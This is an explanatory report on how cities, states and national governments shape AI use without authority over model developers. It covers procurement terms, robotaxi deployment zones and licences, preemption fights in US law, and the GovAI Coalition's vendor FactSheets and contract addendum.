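# Regulating the use of AI without authority over the model: procurement, deployment zones, operator licences and data conditions

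## What is left to regulate when a government has no say over the model?

Governments can regulate how companies build artificial intelligence (AI) models, the trained programs at the core of chatbots, self-driving cars and software that ranks job applicants. They can also regulate how people use AI, including who runs a system, where, for what purpose and under whose supervision. Few governments have any authority over the companies that build models, so most can do little about how models are built. But almost all of them buy things, control some land and issue licences, which gives them some say over use.

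A deployment condition is a requirement about where or how an AI system is run, or who runs it. For example, a city might close a street to driverless cars during school hours. A law that makes a company test its model for dangerous abilities before release is not a deployment condition, because it regulates how the company develops the model.

### From the developer to the person affected

Several parties usually handle an AI system before it affects anyone. A small example is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which answered business owners' questions about local rules.

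The developer is the organisation that trains the model. It picks the training data, shapes what the model will and won't do, and decides when to replace or retire a version. The vendor sells a product that runs on a model, its own or someone else's. It chooses the model, writes its standing instructions, connects it to documents and adds filters. The builders of New York's chatbot used Microsoft's cloud computing platform, and the wider MyCity project relied on outside contractors. Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the bot's foundations alone cost nearly $600,000. The operator is whoever runs the system in a given place, here the city government. It decides whether to switch the system on, who may use it, what warning appears beside it and whether a person checks its output. A shop owner who asked the bot about the law could do little except choose whether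 to trust the answer.

The bot frequently advised businesses to break the law, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Mayor Eric Adams left it online while the city worked on the problems, and the site gained a line telling visitors to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice". In early 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to shut it down, partly to save money. Neither mayor could retrain the underlying model. An operator's options are roughly to press the contractors for fixes, add a warning, or switch the bot off.

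Knowledge is also split along the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who know their models' limits and usual failures but not what customers will do with them. The firms in the middle tailor the model to the setting where harm occurs, often with less technical skill than the developer. Users understand their own purposes best but may never hear of faults found further up the chain. Commercial confidentiality stops firms from sharing some of this knowledge. Other risks appear only when components from two firms are combined, so nobody upstream can warn of them. A city that regulates operators is therefore dealing with the people who know the local stakes best but have the least power to change the model.

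The word "deployer" means different things in different texts, which causes confusion. Reed and colleagues use it for the firm in the middle, and call the organisation that puts the system to work a "user". In the European Union's AI Act, the "deployer" is the organisation that puts the system to work, and the company that develops the system is the "provider".

One company can also hold several roles at once. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes this of developers that distribute models themselves. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, both develops its driving software and runs a fleet, so a government that puts a condition on its service deals directly with the software's developer. In a case like MyCity, the same condition would have to be passed back to the developer through a chain of contracts, and might never reach it.

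Some fixes work best when made to the model itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, which might reproduce sensitive material from its training data. One change to the model prevents this more reliably than separate safeguards at every firm that uses the model.

### Why most governments cannot reach the developer

The most common obstacle is that the model's developer is based in another country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits the United States with 50 notable AI models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The count comes from a list hand-picked by the research group Epoch AI, so the small numbers are uncertain, but the gap between the top two and everyone else is clear. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone released 42 of the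 year's 95 models. A government elsewhere can pass a law about training, but it has no headquarters to inspect and no staff to summon. The European Union partly overcomes this through the size of its market, and its AI Act places duties on foreign model providers too, but a country of five million people has less bargaining power.

A city or state in a country that does have developers can face a different problem, because a higher government may hold the power to regulate them or want it. US states are not shut out altogether, since California, New York and Illinois have all legislated on the most powerful models. But the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill would leave alone state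 rules on use and deployment, and on what states themselves buy. Preemption is the legal term for a higher government's law displacing or forbidding a lower government's rules. Federal AI proposals have so far focused preemption most heavily on rules for developers.

In 2025, 45 of those 95 models were released through an application programming interface, meaning that the model stays on the developer's servers and customers send it requests over the internet from wherever they are. No copy enters the country. A government can try to have access blocked, but users can get around a block. When OpenAI cut off Italian users in 2023 after an order from Italy's data protection authority, use of tools that disguise a computer's location went up. The next most common form of release was unrestricted open weights, which anyone can download, modify and run. A local copy then exists, but the developer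 no longer controls what people do with it, and the regulator has no single company to hold responsible.

### The four levers

A lever is something a government can grant on certain conditions or withhold. Four levers require no authority over the developer, and they differ in what the government can withhold.

- Money. Through procurement, the process by which a public body buys goods and services, a government can refuse to pay for a system unless the vendor meets its terms.
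- Territory. A government can limit a system to a deployment zone: certain roads, areas or premises.
- Permission. A government can require a licence or permit from whoever runs the system, and suspend it.
- Data. A government can hold back records that a company wants, or make the company's own data part of the price for something else.

Data differs from the other three tools because the company usually holds it. Cities have some useful information, such as which streets will close for a parade, but governments more often want records that the company has, such as those of trips and crashes. A government can enforce a demand for these records mainly by making it a condition of a contract, a zone or a licence.

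A lever is strong if the company needs what the government withholds, cannot get it elsewhere, and cannot break the condition unnoticed. A robotaxi company needs streets, but it can operate elsewhere if one town refuses, so a small town has little leverage. A large city with many paying riders has more, because the company cannot find those passengers anywhere else. Violations are also fairly easy to detect, since a police officer can see a car in a closed street.

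MyCity differs because the city's money gave it leverage over the firm that assembled the bot but very little over the companies behind it. A $600,000 project could matter a good deal to a contractor but would be trivial for Microsoft. However, anyone could check the product, and journalists did so by typing in questions. Hiring software is harder to check because the scoring happens out of sight, and an employer who skipped a required test looks from outside much like one who ran it. An employer may badly need to recruit in a given city, but need and scarcity don't give the city much leverage if nobody can see the breach.

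### Who governs a robotaxi

A robotaxi is a for-hire passenger car that can drive without a person at the wheel. In the United States, three levels of government regulate robotaxis. This division of authority will come up often because other AI systems have none so well worked out.

The federal government regulates the vehicle through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for new cars, from brake hoses to airbags, investigates defects and can require recalls. States license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles and set the rules on insurance liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) also explains that, by statute, where a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state or city may have its own standard for that aspect only if it is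 identical.

Cities can close lanes, allocate the kerb, write parking tickets, tow vehicles and decide through zoning where a robotaxi fleet can park and charge overnight. But city officials have "few—if any—tools" to steer robotaxi companies towards local goals, according to NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide from the association of city transport officials. How much a city can do depends largely on its state. Florida and Texas forbid local regulation of robotaxis altogether, while in California the state handles the permits.

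The division between federal regulation of vehicles and state regulation of drivers relies on the car and the driver being separate. A robotaxi's driving software is both vehicle equipment and the driver, so it falls under both authorities. Britain dealt with this in one national statute, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which provides for certifying both vehicles and operators and includes what Reed and colleagues call "effectively a driving test" for the cars.

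The United States has not settled how to divide authority over automated driving between federal and state governments. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, guidance from 2017, urged states to leave the safety design and performance of the software to the federal Department of Transportation. By March 2026, NHTSA had finished only one rule on automated driving, about protecting occupants in a crash, and had ten others at earlier stages. Meanwhile, 43 states had passed their own laws, by the Congressional Research Service's count. As of July 2026, Congress had still not passed legislation to clarify the roles, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*.

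Two bills in that article show different ways a lower government can regulate robotaxis. One in Washington, D.C., would cap their number and charge operators 15 cents a mile, partly so that empty cars don't circle in search of riders. Both measures are conditions on the use of streets. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* lists D.C. as still requiring a driver in every autonomous vehicle. A New Jersey bill would require cameras plus at least two other sensors, which would in effect shut out Tesla's camera-only service. Formally, this is a rule about which cars may use the state's roads, but a company without those sensors could comply only by building a different car.

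The company behind a self-driving system also sets limits on it, called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the company declares the system fit. A deployment zone is the government's decision about where the system may run, and it can match the company's limits or be stricter.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from robotaxis and hiring software

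Robotaxis and automated hiring tools are commercial AI products that local governments have tried to govern for several years, so there is a record to examine. Robotaxis carry passengers in Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix, among other cities, and Stanford HAI describes autonomous vehicles as having reached mass-scale deployment. Since 2023 New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have a bias audit, an independent test of whether the tool selects some groups at lower rates than others. Algorithm registers, the public lists that some governments keep of the algorithmic systems they use, also provide some evidence, but they cover only the government's own systems.

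Robotaxis and hiring tools are very different from a general-purpose chatbot. A robotaxi does one job in one place, and people often witness its failures. A hiring tool also does one job, and an auditor can compare its numerical results between groups. A chatbot drafts letters, gives medical advice and writes code for people in thousands of jurisdictions at once, and its failure may be a single sentence in a private conversation. When a resident opens one on a phone, there is no road to close and no local operator to license. The four levers also don't affect a person abroad who uses the same model to attack a hospital's computers. MyCity was easier to deal with only because the city had already limited the chatbot to one task on one website.

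AI agents widen the difference further, since the user sets the goal and the system chooses the means, sometimes by recruiting other AI systems. For a related reason, Reed and colleagues largely leave self-driving vehicles out of their analysis. The testing and certification rules for these vehicles fit one activity so closely that it is hard to draw general conclusions from them. Their caution seems right, since the success of a robotaxi permit is decent evidence that permits would work for delivery robots or drones, but much weaker evidence that they would work for chatbots.

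## What legal powers do cities and states have over AI use, and who can take them away?

A government's power to use any of the four levers depends on the governments above it. American states have a general power, called the police power, to legislate for health, safety and welfare unless the US Constitution or a valid federal law prevents it. Cities have no such power of their own. In *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court held that a city is a creation of its state, which can expand, reduce or withdraw the city's powers as it sees fit.

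### Where a city's powers come from

States give cities power in two ways, and many states mix them. Under Dillon's Rule, a city may do only what state law expressly grants or clearly implies, and courts resolve doubts against the city. Under home rule, the state constitution or a general statute lets a city legislate on local matters without specific permission from the legislature. Texas lets cities of more than 5,000 people adopt home rule, and Illinois gives it automatically to those above 25,000. In most states, the legislature can still override what a home-rule city has done.

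Cities' powers over AI use come from different sources. Procurement needs the least permission because nearly every city can sign contracts, although state purchasing law sets some of the terms. Cities manage kerbs, parking and lane closures mostly because a state vehicle code lets them, and the code may reserve everything else to the state. California's code forbids local ordinances on any matter it covers unless it expressly allows them. Some cities also own airports, depots and car parks, where they can set terms much as a landlord would.

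Cities can lose licensing powers more easily. They have licensed taxis for generations, but most states took over regulating Uber and Lyft within a few years of the companies' arrival. A robotaxi might count as a taxi, a ride-hailing car or neither, depending on definitions that legislators wrote with human drivers in mind. NACTO therefore advises city staff to check their existing for-hire vehicle rules and look for easy changes to the definitions. A city may find that it already has a usable licensing power, or that a ride-hailing statute removed it years ago. In Britain, by contrast, national law requires the consent of local licensing authorities for some automated passenger services.

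### Express and implied preemption

In express preemption, a higher government's law explicitly forbids or displaces lower governments' rules, and its wording determines how much power they lose. Since 2017, Illinois has barred local governments, including home-rule cities, from prohibiting vehicles with automated driving systems, which leaves some room for rules short of a ban. Texas passed a much broader law the same year that bars cities from regulating the operation of these vehicles at all. Texas courts uphold limits on home-rule cities only if the legislature has made them unmistakably clear, and cities have little ground to argue that this law is unclear.

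In implied preemption, a court finds that a higher law overrides a local one without relying on an express clause. It may do so because nobody could obey both laws, because the local rule would frustrate the higher law's purpose, or because the higher law occupies the whole field. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that Honda was negligent under local law for leaving out an airbag. A federal standard had deliberately let carmakers choose among several ways of protecting occupants, so that airbags would be introduced gradually. The Supreme Court barred the claim by five votes to four because it would have obstructed that plan, even though the statute's express preemption clause did not cover it. Implied preemption is harder for a city to predict than express preemption because it depends on how judges interpret a law's purpose.

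A higher law can also set a floor, which lets lower governments add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. Most federal minimum-wage law sets a floor.

### The three situations of US cities

NACTO sorts cities by what their state has done about robotaxis. Florida and Texas are among the states where cities are fully preempted. Florida's 2019 preemption also bars local taxes, fees and for-hire vehicle requirements on autonomous vehicles. Even in these states, NACTO suggests asking which general laws still apply, since a ban on robotaxi rules might not cover parking rules for all cars.

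In California, which NACTO calls state-led, a city can't refuse permits but can send its objections to the state agencies that issue them. Unlike Texas, California has a regulator that can act on a city's complaint.

Washington and Illinois were still developing a framework when NACTO published its guide in early 2026. State officials there were interested but concerned, and NACTO expected them to create a permit process that gives cities some authority. Cities in such states have the most to gain from lobbying. According to NACTO, police and fire chiefs often argue for local control more persuasively than transport officials do. Illinois already has a 2017 law, under which a city could hope to regulate robotaxis but not to ban them.

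Tennessee moved towards full preemption in steps. A 2015 law stopped local governments from banning a vehicle just because it had autonomous technology. The Automated Vehicles Act of 2017 allowed cars with no human driver on roads across the state if they met its conditions, and treated the driving system as the driver for liability purposes when it was engaged. If Nashville passed an ordinance requiring a person behind the wheel, it would forbid what state law permits, and a court could strike it down for that reason alone.

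### What a government may demand as a buyer

Under the market participant doctrine, federal preemption generally doesn't apply when a state or city sets conditions as a buyer or owner would, even if it could not impose the same conditions by law. Three Supreme Court cases show how far the doctrine extends.

Wisconsin barred companies from selling to the state for three years if they had broken federal labour law in three separate cases within five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the state argued that it was only deciding how to spend its own money. The Supreme Court ruled that the policy was regulation, because it had nothing to do with the quality or price of what Wisconsin was buying. Its aim was to punish labour violations, which Congress had left to a federal board.

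By contrast, the Court upheld a contract condition in *Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders and Contractors* (1993), usually known as *Boston Harbor*. A Massachusetts water authority was cleaning up the harbour under a court order, at a cost of about $6 billion over ten years. It required every contractor to accept an agreement with the building unions, which promised in return not to strike. The Court reasoned that a private owner facing the same deadline might well have wanted the same agreement, and that the authority applied it to only one project.

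In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions, which gave the president discretion to tighten or relax them, and the state's blanket penalty undercut that discretion. The Court did not exempt the law for being a purchasing rule.

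A federal appeals court later turned these distinctions into a test in *Cardinal Towing v. City of Bedford* (1999), a dispute over a Texas city's towing contract. A court asks whether the condition reflects the government's own interest in getting what it needs efficiently, judged by how private buyers behave, and whether the condition is too narrow to be a general policy in disguise. A yes to either question may be enough.

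A city that buys a chatbot can therefore safely require accurate answers, access to logs and a right to cancel, because any careful customer might do the same. If it refused to buy anything, even office software, from companies that release AI models without outside testing, it would look more like Wisconsin. The resemblance would matter only if a federal law regulated the same subject, and Congress has not yet passed a general law on AI models. If it does, narrow contract terms tied to the product will survive much more easily than boycotts.

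The doctrine doesn't protect a city from its own state. A legislature can decide what its cities may put in their contracts, and many states already forbid cities to require union agreements like Boston's on public building projects.

### The federal attempts to override state AI laws

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Negotiators had offered to shorten it to five years before the vote. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have covered state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It made no distinction between building AI and using it, so it threatened the whole range of deployment conditions.

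President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge those laws in court. The order also used federal funding to put pressure on states. It instructed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and deny the states on that list certain federal broadband money. It told other agencies to consider making grants conditional on a state not passing, or not enforcing, a conflicting AI law.

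The order gives only limited protection to state procurement and use of AI. Section 8 directs two White House advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws, and tells them not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data centres, or "State government procurement and use of AI". That exemption covers only the proposed legislation. The sections on lawsuits and grants have no similar exemption, so the Justice Department could in principle challenge a state's purchasing rules. The exemption mentions state governments but not cities.

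An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only a federal statute, a regulation with a statute behind it, or a court ruling can displace one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has made this objection at every stage. He did so again in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement on the theory that a law like Colorado's AI Act is impliedly preempted to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation.

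Colorado had already weakened its AI law by then. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the state's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, but a state under this kind of pressure can weaken its law long before a court decides whether the federal government can override it.

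In its March 2026 requests to Congress, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", Biometric Update reported. It also asked Congress to stop states from unduly burdening lawful uses of AI. This second request could limit how states and cities use procurement, deployment zones, operator licences and data conditions, because a robotaxi fee or an audit requirement could count as an undue burden, depending on who decides.

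In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more narrowly worded draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Trahan's office, it would have placed a three-year bar on state and local laws specifically targeting the development of AI models, while sparing laws on use and deployment. For example, California would have lost its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of its law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

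The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced on 23 July, is narrower still. It would bar states and cities only from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, such as outside audits. Rep. Trahan's office says it would spare laws protecting minors, along with state procurement and rules on use. The bill would probably not affect a city that asked bidders only about the product it was buying, but a city that demanded its own catastrophic-risk audit from a developer might have to argue that this was a purchasing term, and the office's summary mentions only states' purchasing rules.

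*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September that would make developers guard against catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of some models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, so people outside the talks could not tell whether the bill would override all state AI laws or only rules for developers.

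*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. At the start of December there was still no federal statute overriding state AI laws. A Democratic majority takes over the House in January. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's newest summary, from 19 November, calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Someone would then have to decide which laws are more protective. It is easy to compare a 72-hour reporting deadline with a 15-day one, but much harder to compare two different kinds of audit.

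### Testing the line between development and use

Both House texts rely on a distinction between developing AI and using it, which can be tested against two local rules. One bars employers from using software to rank job applicants unless the software has had a bias audit. The other keeps camera-only robotaxis off the roads, as New Jersey's bill would in effect. The table shows whether each rule would be likely to survive under the federal proposals. These are interpretations, since no court has applied any of the proposals to rules like these.

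| Proposal | Audit rule for hiring software | Rule against camera-only robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, dropped July 2025 | Blocked | Probably blocked |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Stands, but open to lawsuits and grant conditions | Stands, with the same exposure |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Probably survives | Probably survives, with more doubt |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Survives | Survives |
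| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

The audit rule binds the employer, so it looks like a rule on use. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws don't separate development from deployment neatly, and it mentions assessments required before a system is used in employment. According to Trahan's FAQ, the June draft protects rules on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model. An audit for one more customer clearly comes after deployment if the vendor has already sold its ranking software to hundreds of employers. But if the software is new, the audit comes before anyone has used it, and the vendor may well be the company that trained the model.

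The content of the rule matters more than its timing. An employer can publish an audit without any change to the model. If the city also set a maximum gap between groups, a vendor whose software failed would have to retrain or adjust it, and the rule would start to resemble regulation of development. Separately, the executive order is aimed at laws that may push models into false results to avoid unequal outcomes, and at laws that compel "developers or deployers" to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. A duty to publish audit results is therefore more vulnerable under the order than under either House text, even though it does not require changes to the model.

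The sensor rule, by contrast, is written as a rule about roads, but a company that had to add sensors would probably also have to retrain its driving software, which learned from the old sensors' data. Even so, a court reading the June draft literally could hold that a rule about hardware doesn't "specifically" regulate the development of a model. American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, also asked where the draft's line between development and deployment should fall.

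Older law about vehicles is a bigger threat to the sensor rule than any of the AI proposals. *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004) concerned rules that required operators of buses, street sweepers and other fleets around Los Angeles to choose low-emission models when they bought vehicles. The air-quality agency argued that it was regulating buyers, while federal law only forbade states to set emission standards for manufacturers. The Supreme Court held that requiring people to buy only certain vehicles was also a way of enforcing a standard. If judges took the same view of sensors, the rule would be struck down even if it were described as a condition on road use.

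The federal government currently has no safety standard for the sensors that driving software uses, which a state rule would have to match. It could write one, or it could follow the pattern in *Geier* and deliberately leave the choice of sensors to manufacturers. The second choice would give a company a good argument for implied preemption.

Here too, governments have more freedom as buyers than as regulators. The car safety statute lets states and cities set higher requirements for vehicles they obtain for their own use. After the *Engine Manufacturers* ruling, an appeals court upheld the Los Angeles rules as they applied to state and local government fleets. A city could therefore refuse to buy camera-only shuttles even if it can't keep camera-only robotaxis off its streets.

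### One national rule or many local ones

The case for a single national standard is strongest for rules about the model itself. Developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so a training requirement in California changes the product for people in Ohio, who had no vote on it. The executive order objects to state laws that regulate beyond state borders, and adds that 50 sets of rules burden start-ups most. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte likewise presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's office adds that state attorneys general could also enforce a single federal standard.

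Opponents reply that Congress may take away state rules without putting much in their place. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the June draft turned the current floor into "a federal ceiling". He told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that state legislators had been a backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Congress's record on AI in 2025 and 2026 supports him. States can also learn from one another's mistakes, and a bad rule in one state does less damage than a bad national rule.

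The patchwork argument is weaker against more local rules. A company can obey a school-hours closure in one city without changing anything for its customers elsewhere, and it already has to keep track of roadworks and parades. But separate city permits could still create a patchwork. Los Angeles County contains 88 cities, and if each could require its own permit, a robotaxi might need several for one trip to the airport. That is a good reason for the state to issue the permits, but a much weaker reason to stop cities from closing a street or charging for use of the kerb.

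## What can a government require of the AI it buys?

A government has more legal freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, but its bargaining power is greatest before it signs a contract. While several companies are competing, each has a reason to accept the government's terms. Once the government has signed and its staff rely on the product, the vendor has much less reason to agree to new ones.

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how US cities buy AI. The researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and read the cities' procurement handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. Most interviewees worked in IT or innovation departments, and all spoke under pseudonyms. The researchers recruited them through professional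 contacts and those contacts' colleagues, which skewed the sample towards large cities, and did not interview vendors or residents. The study is therefore good evidence of how a purchase can go wrong, but not of how often it does. Five of the seven cities could not build AI systems themselves, so they depended on what vendors would sell them.

### One purchase, from need to renewal

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about building permits. The planning department first decides what it needs. No vendor can refuse the conditions it sets at this stage, because it has not yet approached one. It might limit the bot to official web pages, keep a phone line open, or decide against a bot altogether. Some cities also assess the risks at this stage. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) describes a template handbook that has staff judge how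 severe the harm from a system could be and whether the people affected could opt out. Projects with minimal risk skip the full review.

Next the city publishes a tender, which US officials often call a request for proposals. It describes what the city wants and sets conditions for all companies that choose to bid. In one purchase that a procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues, ten evaluators scored each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. If no criterion covers accuracy or bias, a vendor loses no points for ignoring them. Cities' usual criteria for software, such as security and ease of set-up, were not enough to catch problems with accuracy or bias. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor.

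Many vendors' answers leave out what the city most wants to know. Staff described vendors who claimed intellectual property rights and would not explain their training data or give accuracy figures for different demographic groups. Some governments have a procedure for this. The form in the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* requires reviewers who find the model documentation insufficient to request more before proceeding. Even full answers can be hard to use. Jennifer, who manages privacy in a large city, said her department asked vendors for a statistic on how well their predictions fit the data, but did not know what counted as a good score.

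When a vendor refuses to provide information during review, the effect depends on whether reviewers can stop the purchase. Rebecca, an IT director, worked in a city where reviewers had to approve every AI purchase. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she turned the product down. In other cities reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

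The contract makes the conditions enforceable. Michigan paid $52 million for MiDAS, a system that wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. According to the Federation of American Scientists, neither that contract nor the $78 million contract for its replacement had meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent audits. If a vendor refuses such terms, the government can drop the demand, go to another bidder or abandon the purchase. Unrealistic terms can prolong negotiations or make them fail, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*.

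The cities in the Johnson study usually had to sign a contract before they could use the system, which made negotiating harder because they had not yet seen its faults. Several employees regretted their terms only after the harm appeared. One city, while struggling to reach a vendor, found out that its contract allowed it five support calls by phone. A trial before the main contract would help, because staff could test the permit chatbot on real questions before the city committed to buying it.

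Renewal gives the city another chance to bargain if it can credibly threaten to leave. Open Contracting Partnership (2026) recommends a short first term, a right to terminate on 60 to 90 days' notice, and asking every vendor whether the city can take its data with it. The city also needs evidence of how the product performed. Hana, an IT analyst, wanted to know whether her city's gunshot detection system still worked, but the vendor gave the city no evaluations and no advice on how to do them, so her department had to devise its own measures. Few cities are likely to do that for every product, and many of the employees interviewed thought evaluation was the vendor's job.

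### The GovAI Coalition's two instruments

In 2023, companies hesitated to answer San José's questions about privacy and data use in their products. The city's staff found that other governments had the same problem, and in November they brought about 50 agencies together to form the GovAI Coalition (GovAI Coalition, *Government AI Coalition*). By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*). The Coalition publishes templates that any agency can adapt, including the risk handbook. Its two main tools for purchases are the AI FactSheet and the Vendor Agreement.

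The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a form with 23 open-ended questions for the vendor. The form requires the vendor to describe the training data and whether it was all legally obtained, how the company tested the system, and the system's current performance and biases. The vendor also has to explain when the system performs poorly, what errors it makes, and whether a customer can stay on the current version when the model changes. The option to stay on a version matters a good deal for a chatbot, because an update could invalidate the city's testing. The vendor must also say whether anyone has studied the system's bias or accuracy, and whether the agency may read the study.

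The Vendor Agreement is an addendum that a city attaches to its contract with a vendor. According to the GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), the agreement's ten provisions cover matters including performance, algorithmic bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. The vendor must also submit a FactSheet and keep it up to date. A vendor that never corrected its FactSheet would therefore be breaking a contract, whereas it would risk little if it had filled in the form voluntarily.

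Most cities in the Johnson study planned to use only the parts of the two documents that mattered most to them. That is sensible for each city, but it makes a single standard less useful to vendors.

### Have vendors complied?

In March 2024 the GovAI Coalition aimed to have 100 FactSheets in its public registry by that September and 200 by March 2025. In August 2025 it had a little over 50, according to its slides (GovAI Coalition, 2025), although its membership had grown from about 150 agencies to 850. Vendors can also send FactSheets directly to buyers, so the registry doesn't include all of them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used the form.

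In the same study, two researchers used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, to score 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 got full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". On performance, 21 reported no results, and most of those named a measure but gave no number. None of the vendors who did report results had tested on a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products. One vendor's claim of "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" is of almost no use to a buyer.

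Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and the interviews suggest two reasons for the thin answers. First, the FactSheets are public. Small companies saw them as a way to attract customers and feared that competitors would copy any technical details. One said that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that anyone can obtain it under public records laws. Second, many vendors build on a model from a company such as OpenAI and don't know how that company trained it, so a more demanding form would not get this information from them. Cities could address the first problem by letting vendors disclose sensitive details in confidence, though public records laws might limit this. To solve the second, vendors would have to get the information from the model's developer, and few small vendors can insist on that.

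The researchers advise agencies to treat the FactSheet as the start of a conversation and to add their own audits, pilots or tests. This seems right, and the form is still useful as a starting point. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the buyer can ask who the reviewers are and what they check.

There is much less evidence that vendors have changed their contracts. Sharma and Adler (2024) write in *The Power of the Collective Purse* that members struggled to get FactSheets from vendors individually and did better together, but the paper gives no figures. The Coalition's August 2025 slides give the number of agencies, FactSheets and shared contracts, but not the number of vendors that have accepted the Vendor Agreement. The agreement's effect on contract terms is therefore unknown.

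### Bargaining with large vendors

Staff in the Johnson study had some good experiences with vendors. One vendor was open about the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city then avoided using them where their accuracy was low. But the researchers heard many more stories of vendors who would not share basic information, amend their terms or make changes the city wanted. Employees repeatedly said they lacked leverage.

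Products that cities already owned caused some of the worst trouble. Six of the 19 employees described struggling to switch off AI features that vendors had built into office software and other systems their city needed. Others said vendors would not let their city opt out of having its data used for training. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were "uncomfortable with their AI notetaker". Zoom has close substitutes, but replacing the software that runs a city's email and documents could take years. A city's size probably matters less here than how easily it can do without the product.

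Employees' authority inside the city also affected what they could get from vendors. Those who could influence the final decision felt able to walk away from a bad offer, while those who couldn't saw colleagues accept it. A city can change this by giving its reviewers a veto, as Rebecca's city did, and it doesn't need any vendor's consent. The veto would help more in a competitive tender than in a dispute over office software, but it costs nothing to adopt.

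### How AI escapes review

Governments usually set conditions on AI through tenders and contracts, but Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities get most of their AI by other routes. They base this on interviews rather than a count of purchases, so the proportion is uncertain.

A free product can avoid the procurement process entirely. In 2018 the public learned that police in New Orleans had been using software donated by Palantir, a data analysis company, to predict where to send officers. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) reports that because the city paid nothing, the gift did not trigger the usual checks, such as debate and approval by the city council, and some council members did not know about it. Laws that require council approval for surveillance technology can close this gap if they cover gifts. Today the free product is often just a chatbot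 or transcription tool that an employee opens in a browser. Adrian, an IT director in a large city, recalled an employee using a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor.

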